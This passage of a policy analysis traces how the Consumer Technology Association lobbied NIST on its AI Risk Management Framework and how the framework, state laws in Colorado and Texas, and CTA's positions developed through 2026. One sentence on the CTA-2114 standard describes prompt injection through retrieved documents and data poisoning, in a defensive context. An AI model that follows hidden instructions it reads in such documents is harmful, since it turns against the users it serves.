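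NIST adopted several of ITI's other suggestions. ITI proposed a sentence about the lack of industry consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods", and NIST used nearly all of it, dropping the word "industry". ITI argued that companies should compare an AI system's risks with those of the human process it replaces, and NIST added a paragraph headed "Human baseline". NIST also announced a roadmap for further work, which ITI had requested. But NIST did not adopt ITI's main structural request, a separate function called Respond to deal with incidents. ITI had asked for this at every stage since the concept paper, but the Core still has four functions.

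NIST made significant changes to text it borrowed from Amazon Web Services. Amazon proposed a paragraph explaining that the developer of a pre-trained model may see risks differently from the company that deploys it, and NIST copied most of this explanation. Amazon's next sentence made the deployer responsible for creating a trustworthy system for its particular use, which would have suited Amazon because it sells AI tools to other businesses. NIST wrote instead that "all involved AI actors share responsibilities". Amazon had also claimed that AI with proper controls could "fix" inequitable outcomes, and NIST changed "fix" to "mitigate and manage".

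These borrowings make it more believable that NIST's staff worked with CTA's text in the same way. They also make CTA's success look ordinary, since NIST used sentences from several commenters. In version 1.0, NIST describes the process only in general terms, saying that responses to the request for information, three workshops, comments on the concept paper and both drafts, public forums and many small meetings all "informed" the framework. It does not attribute individual changes to commenters there, so the evidence of their influence comes mostly from comparing wording.

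### What CTA did not get

NIST met the cybersecurity request only in part. CTA wanted guidance on protecting data, models and algorithms from tampering, on continuing audits to detect unauthorized access, and on sharing data and models safely. In version 1.0, NIST referred readers to its Cybersecurity Framework and other existing guidance, but conceded that such guidance does not fully address attacks specific to machine learning. Those sources offer useful security advice, but the AI framework itself contains little of the detail CTA wanted.

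CTA had proposed four data steps for the Map function: inventory the data, classify it, look for possible sources of corruption, and analyze the risks of each data set. These steps are practical, and NIST could have suggested them without prescribing anything, but it kept its three short considerations. It also moved further from CTA's 2021 request to recognize the benefits of broad data collection. Version 1.0 added the threat to privacy from AI's capacity to aggregate data to its list of AI risks, along with advice that systems trained on large sets of sensitive data may deserve higher priority.

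CTA had more success in asking that sellers inform buyers. A new outcome under Manage calls for documenting the risks that remain for "downstream acquirers" and end users after mitigation. NIST did not ask developers to make fine-tuning possible, although it wrote that how much a deployer can customize a system may affect its priority.

CTA's proposal for fixed risk categories failed again, and the industry was divided on it. ITI wanted criteria to help organizations judge risk themselves and said it was not asking NIST to "bucket" particular uses as high-risk. Amazon, however, wanted an explicit discussion of low-risk and high-risk uses, because extensive testing might not be worth the cost for a harmless product. NIST ultimately advised that lower-risk systems may need less attention. It mentioned hiring and housing only as possible subjects for profiles, so it did not produce the official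 list of high-risk uses that CTA's April examples could have led to.

Small firms again received no relief. Nor did NIST mention legal immunity, which CTA itself had left out of its September filing.

The result was mixed for CTA on bias and tradeoffs. NIST now referred to managing "harmful bias", where the second draft had often said "bias", which fits CTA's argument that nobody can eliminate bias entirely. It also softened its claim that tradeoffs are "always involved" to "usually involved" and gave examples, such as a conflict between making a system interpretable and protecting privacy. But NIST added that organizations should resolve these conflicts in a way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable". Version 1.0 therefore allows companies the freedom CTA had requested to make contextual decisions, provided they can explain them.

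### Standards, voluntariness and compliance

Version 1.0 cites none of CTA's standards. NIST took its definitions mainly from ISO, ISO/IEC and the OECD, and referred readers to its own publications. CTA had apparently stopped promoting its standards to NIST, since its September filing does not mention CTA-2089, ANSI/CTA-2090 or CTA-2096. More lobbying might not have helped. CTA, ITI and Amazon had all promoted ISO/IEC 23894, and Amazon had drafted a table matching the standard's clauses to NIST's functions, but Version 1.0 doesn't cite it either. NIST did add advice that safety work should align with existing standards for a sector or application. A health-care company could follow this advice by using either ANSI/CTA-2090 or another organization's standard.

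Congress had required the framework to be voluntary before CTA filed any comments, so CTA can't be credited with that. Other trade associations also supported a voluntary framework. CTIA (2022), for example, praised the second draft as voluntary, flexible and risk-based, and asked NIST to remove any remaining prescriptive language.

The second draft's statement that the framework "is not a compliance mechanism" is a more useful test, because it came close to CTA's position that nobody should turn the framework into regulation. NIST made the point twice in the August draft and had removed both instances by January. It kept the description "law- and regulation-agnostic", but only in an appendix listing the attributes it had aimed for from the start. The deletion did not make the framework binding, but companies lost a sentence they could have quoted to a regulator or legislator who wanted to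 judge them against the framework. CTA had not specifically praised the sentence and may have assumed it would stay.

The associations also disagreed about how much the Playbook should refer to law. CTIA wanted NIST to remove references to legal and regulatory regimes, fearing that they would compromise the framework's neutrality. CTA had asked in 2021 for criteria to help companies comply with existing law, and in September 2022 it asked whether the Playbook's audits should be based on legislation. NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the Playbook, begins with legal and regulatory requirements, including those on discrimination and privacy.

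### Reactions in January 2023

NIST collected statements about the framework on its website, beneath a reminder that the framework's success would depend on widespread use. The statements are favorable, and ITI, CTIA, BSA, the Chamber of Commerce, Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Microsoft all contributed. CTA did not, but its absence is only weak evidence of its opinion of the framework.

Groups outside industry also approved of the framework. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group that had commented throughout the drafting, was pleased that it addressed discrimination and stressed fairness. The group had used earlier drafts to develop its own method for auditing AI in housing and lending. The Partnership on AI also welcomed the framework, as did the Future of Life Institute, which warned that ignoring AI's long-term implications could have "existential effects". These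 groups and CTA have different goals, but they could all support the same text partly because NIST left many decisions, including how much risk to accept, to the organizations using it.

This discretion was less attractive to the American Civil Liberties Union, which is not among the organizations that gave welcoming statements. In its comments on the second draft, the ACLU had argued that communities affected by AI should be "key decision-makers" and not just consulted. In version 1.0, NIST added an outcome on letting affected communities report problems and appeal a system's results. But it still assigned them an advisory role, and it weakened one provision for consulting them. The second draft had called for organizations to consult affected communities when assessing their measurements and controls. Version 1.0 calls for this only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a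 company that tolerates more risk may decide to consult them less.

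## 2023 to 2026: CTA's position after publication

### The letter and survey of June 2023

Almost three months after NIST published the framework, Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, who led the Senate's consumer protection subcommittee, asked CTA how its members were applying it to consumer products. CTA surveyed its members and replied on 20 June (Consumer Technology Association, 2023). TechNet, a network of technology executives, had replied to the same senators in May without conducting a survey (TechNet, 2023).

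Many of the respondents both developed and deployed AI, most often machine learning and image recognition systems. The table gives the main results in CTA's wording.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Already have a risk management or governance framework for AI | "Vast majority" |
| Know the AI RMF | "Vast majority" |
| Intend to implement some elements of it | "More than half" |
| Believe they can apply it "easily" | "Only a few" |
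| Believe it would benefit from improvement | "All" |
| Intend to contribute case studies or tutorials | "A small percentage" |

CTA did not report how many members it surveyed, how many answered, the percentages, or the wording of the questions. It had well over a thousand member companies, so a "vast majority" of respondents could mean anywhere from nine companies to nine hundred. Companies that already knew the framework were probably more likely to answer, which would inflate the result for familiarity. An intention to implement "some elements" commits a company to very little, since a single outcome from the Core would be enough. CTA wrote that many members could not yet tell how much of the framework they would implement.

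The unanimous result depends on the question, since few people would say that a document less than five months old could not be improved. Respondents' priorities included the process for framing risk and the relationship between risk and trustworthiness, which had been CTA's complaint in 2021. If members raised this unprompted, it is decent evidence that CTA had represented them well, but it is much weaker evidence if they chose it from a list that CTA had drawn up.

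In the letter, CTA also mixed the survey results with its own requests, some of which reused sentences from its September 2022 filing. It repeated its points about unmeasurable risk, which NIST had already accepted, and about systems that buyers can fine-tune, which NIST had not accepted. The letter therefore doesn't reliably show which of these views the members held.

### Good faith and safe harbor

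In the same letter, CTA acknowledged that the framework offered no formal safe harbor, but argued that following the framework's principles "should be evidence that an organization has worked in good faith" to reduce harm. It added that an express safe harbor could help companies develop and deploy AI.

A court can weigh evidence of good faith against other evidence, such as a company's failure to act on complaints. A safe harbor is stronger, because it protects a company that qualifies even if its system hurt somebody. CTA did not explain why companies should have this protection, but there is a reasonable case for it. Risk management costs money, and more companies will pay for it if they get some legal certainty in return.

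It is hard to decide whether a company has followed the AI RMF, because the framework lets organizations choose their own risk tolerance and use as much of the text as suits them. CTA valued that flexibility, but a safe harbor needs a test that a company can fail. If legislators write a strict test, the framework becomes prescriptive for any company that wants the protection, while a loose test could let a company qualify with paperwork alone.

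In 2021 CTA had asked that the framework not become the basis for "strict new regulatory obligations". Its 2023 request for a safe harbor is formally consistent with that, because a safe harbor imposes no obligation, but the two requests are in tension in practice. If following the framework helps a defendant, a plaintiff will argue that ignoring it should hurt one, and companies may then feel they have little choice but to follow it. The 2023 request was still more modest than the "broad immunity" for bias mitigation that CTA had wanted in April 2022.

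CTA attached comments it had sent eight days earlier to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was consulting on AI accountability. In them, it urged the government to give companies time to implement the AI RMF before recommending new rules. TechNet was less wary and advised the senators that future AI regulations should use the framework as a model. CTA also told NTIA that the AI RMF was "already driving an increase" in companies' use of governance frameworks. The survey results do not show an increase, because CTA reported no comparison with the period before January 2023.

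If the government went beyond existing law, CTA wanted the new measures to cover only high-risk decisions that machines make alone. A lender could then avoid the rules by having an employee glance at each automated refusal. Colorado's privacy rules address this by requiring that the human reviewer meaningfully consider the data and have the authority to change the result. CTA described those rules in the same comments but did not propose a similar condition.

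### February 2024: a voluntary framework and a duty to have one

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that gave NIST several new tasks, including developing a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) gave its advice on these tasks in *Comments on National Institute of Standards and Technology's Request for Information*, dated 2 February 2024. CTA asked NIST to keep the companion voluntary and to avoid even an implicit mandate. In the preceding paragraph, however, CTA said its own proposed national AI policy "calls for all companies developing AI to adopt the AI RMF".

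A 2024 leaflet by the Consumer Technology Association sets out the policy more fully. Congress would require developers and deployers to adopt governance frameworks with procedures to map, measure, manage and govern AI risks, the four functions of NIST's Core. Companies with "high-risk" systems would have further obligations, and the federal law would preempt all state and local regulation of AI.

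This is a real change from 2021, because NIST's outline would supply the content of a legal duty, which is close to what CTA had warned against. CTA could argue that it had kept to its old position, since a company could presumably choose a framework other than NIST's, and a duty to have some governance procedures need not be "strict". The most likely reason for the change is preemption, since a mild federal duty is better for companies than many different state laws, some of them tougher.

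CTA also renewed its request for official examples of high-risk uses, which NIST had rejected in 2022 and 2023. This time, it suggested pairing the examples with a case-by-case assessment that considers several factors. Its low-risk examples were home systems that write shopping lists, control the lights or suggest music, an example it had used before.

CTA accepted that audits can reduce harmful bias, but it objected to inflexible audits and to publishing the results, which competitors might exploit. It preferred to let businesses assess themselves. It also saw a consensus that, before deployment, high-risk systems should undergo red-team testing, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. It added that the testers should be independent of the team that built the product. They could evidently work for the same company, since CTA offered its members' internal red teams as a model.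 An internal team may find serious flaws, but outsiders would still have to trust the company's account of the results.

### March 2025: safe harbor and preemption

In a filing of 14 March 2025 on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan, CTA asked for safe harbor protections for companies that had certified their compliance with an accepted standard, "such as the NIST AI RMF or ISO 42001". ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. Under the proposal, a company could certify its own compliance or have a third party certify it.

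Self-certification is the weakest part of the proposal. It would suit small firms that might be unable to afford an outside assessor, but it would also let a company obtain legal protection by declaring itself eligible. CTA did not suggest any check on such declarations or specify which kinds of liability the safe harbor would cover.

As precedents, CTA cited Colorado's AI Act, which gave companies a defense if they complied with the AI RMF, and a similar Virginia bill then awaiting the governor's decision. Elsewhere in the filing, it listed both among the state measures creating a burdensome "patchwork". CTA could consistently support the defense and oppose the rest of the law, but Colorado had offered the defense to companies on which it had also imposed new duties. CTA was asking the federal government for the defense while opposing most of those duties.

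CTA had become more opposed to state AI laws by then. In 2023 it had called a "unified and organized approach" to regulation optimal and cited California's overlapping rules as a warning. In 2024 it called the patchwork of state laws "growing and detrimental". Now it wanted Congress to enact the plan as a statute that overrode conflicting state laws, and counted 781 AI bills in 47 state legislatures in the first 66 days of the year. That figure overstates the burden because companies don't have to comply with bills, many of which never become law. The complaint about differing state laws is more reasonable, particularly for a small company selling in every state.

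CTA changed its tone towards the White House more than its position on NIST. In 2024 it had supported NIST's consultation under President Biden's executive order. It now called the order "misguided", but its specific objection was to mandatory reporting under the Defense Production Act. CTA also told the new administration that NIST had developed the AI RMF at the direction of President Trump's executive order of February 2019. This account was incomplete, though it would have appealed to the administration. NIST attributes the framework to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, while also mentioning the 2019 federal standards plan.

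### March 2026: AI agents

On 9 March 2026, the Consumer Technology Association (2026) filed answers to questions from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about the security of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out actions with software tools. CTA argued that existing cybersecurity practice and the AI RMF already address many of the risks, and that new guidance should align with the framework and not be prescriptive. CTA did not mention safe harbors or state law, probably because the questions were technical.

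In September 2022, CTA asked for more explicit security guidance than NIST later provided. By 2026, it was praising the framework for not being prescriptive and offering its own standard to supply the detail.

### CTA's newer standards

CTA-2114 is one of six AI standards that CTA has cited since the framework's publication but did not offer to NIST in 2021.

| Standard | Subject | Cited by CTA by |
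|---|---|---|
| CTA-2116 | Identifying and managing bias in health-care AI | February 2024 |
| ANSI/CTA-2107-A | Managing and safeguarding data for health-care AI | 2024 |
| CTA-5203 | Security threats and controls for machine learning | 2024 |
| ANSI/CTA-2125 | Best practices for disclosing information | March 2025 |
| ANSI/CTA-2135 | Verifying the performance of predictive health AI | March 2026 |
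| CTA-2114 | Mitigating security threats in machine learning | March 2026 |

Half of the standards concern health care, which fits CTA's 2019 argument that companies would rely more readily on standards for their own sector. CTA-2114 is broader and covers threats such as prompt injection through retrieved content, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that an agent then reads and follows. It recommends controls that include cleaning training data, tracing where data came from to detect poisoned material, and restricting access. An engineer could act on these controls more easily than on the AI RMF's general outcomes.

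In its filings, CTA lists these standards beside the AI RMF as separate examples of good voluntary guidance. It does not claim that they build on the framework or correspond to its functions. In the 2026 filing, it described both CTA-2114 and the AI RMF as "an evolvable framework that organizations can adapt", which suggests a shared philosophy but not a formal connection. A table matching each standard's provisions to NIST's outcomes would be more useful to a company trying to follow both.

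### The framework in late 2026

Version 1.0 remains in use while NIST revises it. According to the notice above the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, NIST still described the revision as in progress and gave no completion date.

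CTA did not ask for these deletions in its March 2025 filing or discuss them a year later. They may affect material it favored. In 2022 CTA listed input from diverse stakeholders among its contributions to the framework and recommended testing AI with varied groups of people. Whether NIST removes such advice depends on how broadly it reads the instruction, since testing a speech system on different accents, for example, is also good engineering.

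NIST has extended the framework through profiles. It published a profile on generative AI in July 2024 and released a concept note for another on critical infrastructure in April 2026. The framework and its profiles remain voluntary.

The framework's name may also change. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency updated the day after the order, has a new title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

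### Colorado removes its link to the framework

Colorado's original AI Act went further than CTA's request about good faith. It required deployers to take "reasonable care" when using AI for consequential decisions about people. They could demonstrate that care by maintaining a risk management program consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

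Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators removed several provisions, including the duty of care, annual impact assessments, the required risk management program and the affirmative defenses, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Companies have less need for the defenses without the duty of care.

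Colorado's replacement of its old law partly suits CTA, which had complained about that law, but it also ends the defense that CTA had cited as a precedent. The new statute requires transparency and gives consumers rights when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision. That is broader than the limit CTA had proposed to NTIA, because it can include decisions in which a person takes part. CTA's March 2026 filing, made two months before the repeal, did not discuss Colorado.

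In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected to Colorado's removal of "important safety and testing requirements", including the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the risk management programs. The same reasoning counts against relying on voluntary guidance. A company can ignore the AI RMF without penalty unless it breaks some other law, and a job applicant rejected by an algorithm has no way to find out whether the employer followed the framework.

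CTA answered in both 2023 and 2024 that laws against discrimination already apply to AI. Colorado's legislators relied on the same idea when they left discrimination to existing law. This is a fair point about remedies but a weaker one about prevention, because discrimination suits usually follow an injury, and applicants may never suspect they have grounds for one. An impact assessment can reveal the bias before anybody applies. CTA concedes some of this by including compulsory governance procedures in its own national policy.

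### Texas gives it legal weight

Texas came closer to the safe harbor CTA wanted. Governor Greg Abbott signed the state's AI law on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* describes it as the fourth state law to regulate AI across sectors. The law, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, applies to anyone who does business in the state, makes products or services that residents use, or develops or deploys AI there.

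The defense is available when the state's attorney general seeks a penalty or an injunction. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reads it as protecting a defendant that substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". The AI RMF would almost certainly qualify under the second category. But the quoted clause ends with the words "an internal review process", and another part of the defense concerns violations that a company discovers through testing. The protection may therefore cover only problems a company finds itself while following a framework, which would be narrower than a general safe harbor and would give companies an incentive to look for problems.

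Substantial compliance is also a stricter condition than the self-certification CTA proposed, because the attorney general can dispute it. But the law matches CTA's preferences well in overriding all local rules on the use of AI (Texas Legislature, 2025), which prevents a patchwork within the state, though not between states. CTA's March 2025 filing predates the law, and CTA did not mention the law in its March 2026 filing.

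Texas legislators tied the defense to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. If NIST rewrites that profile, what companies must do to qualify for the defense will change without a vote in the legislature. This gives trade associations a new reason to comment on NIST's voluntary guidance.
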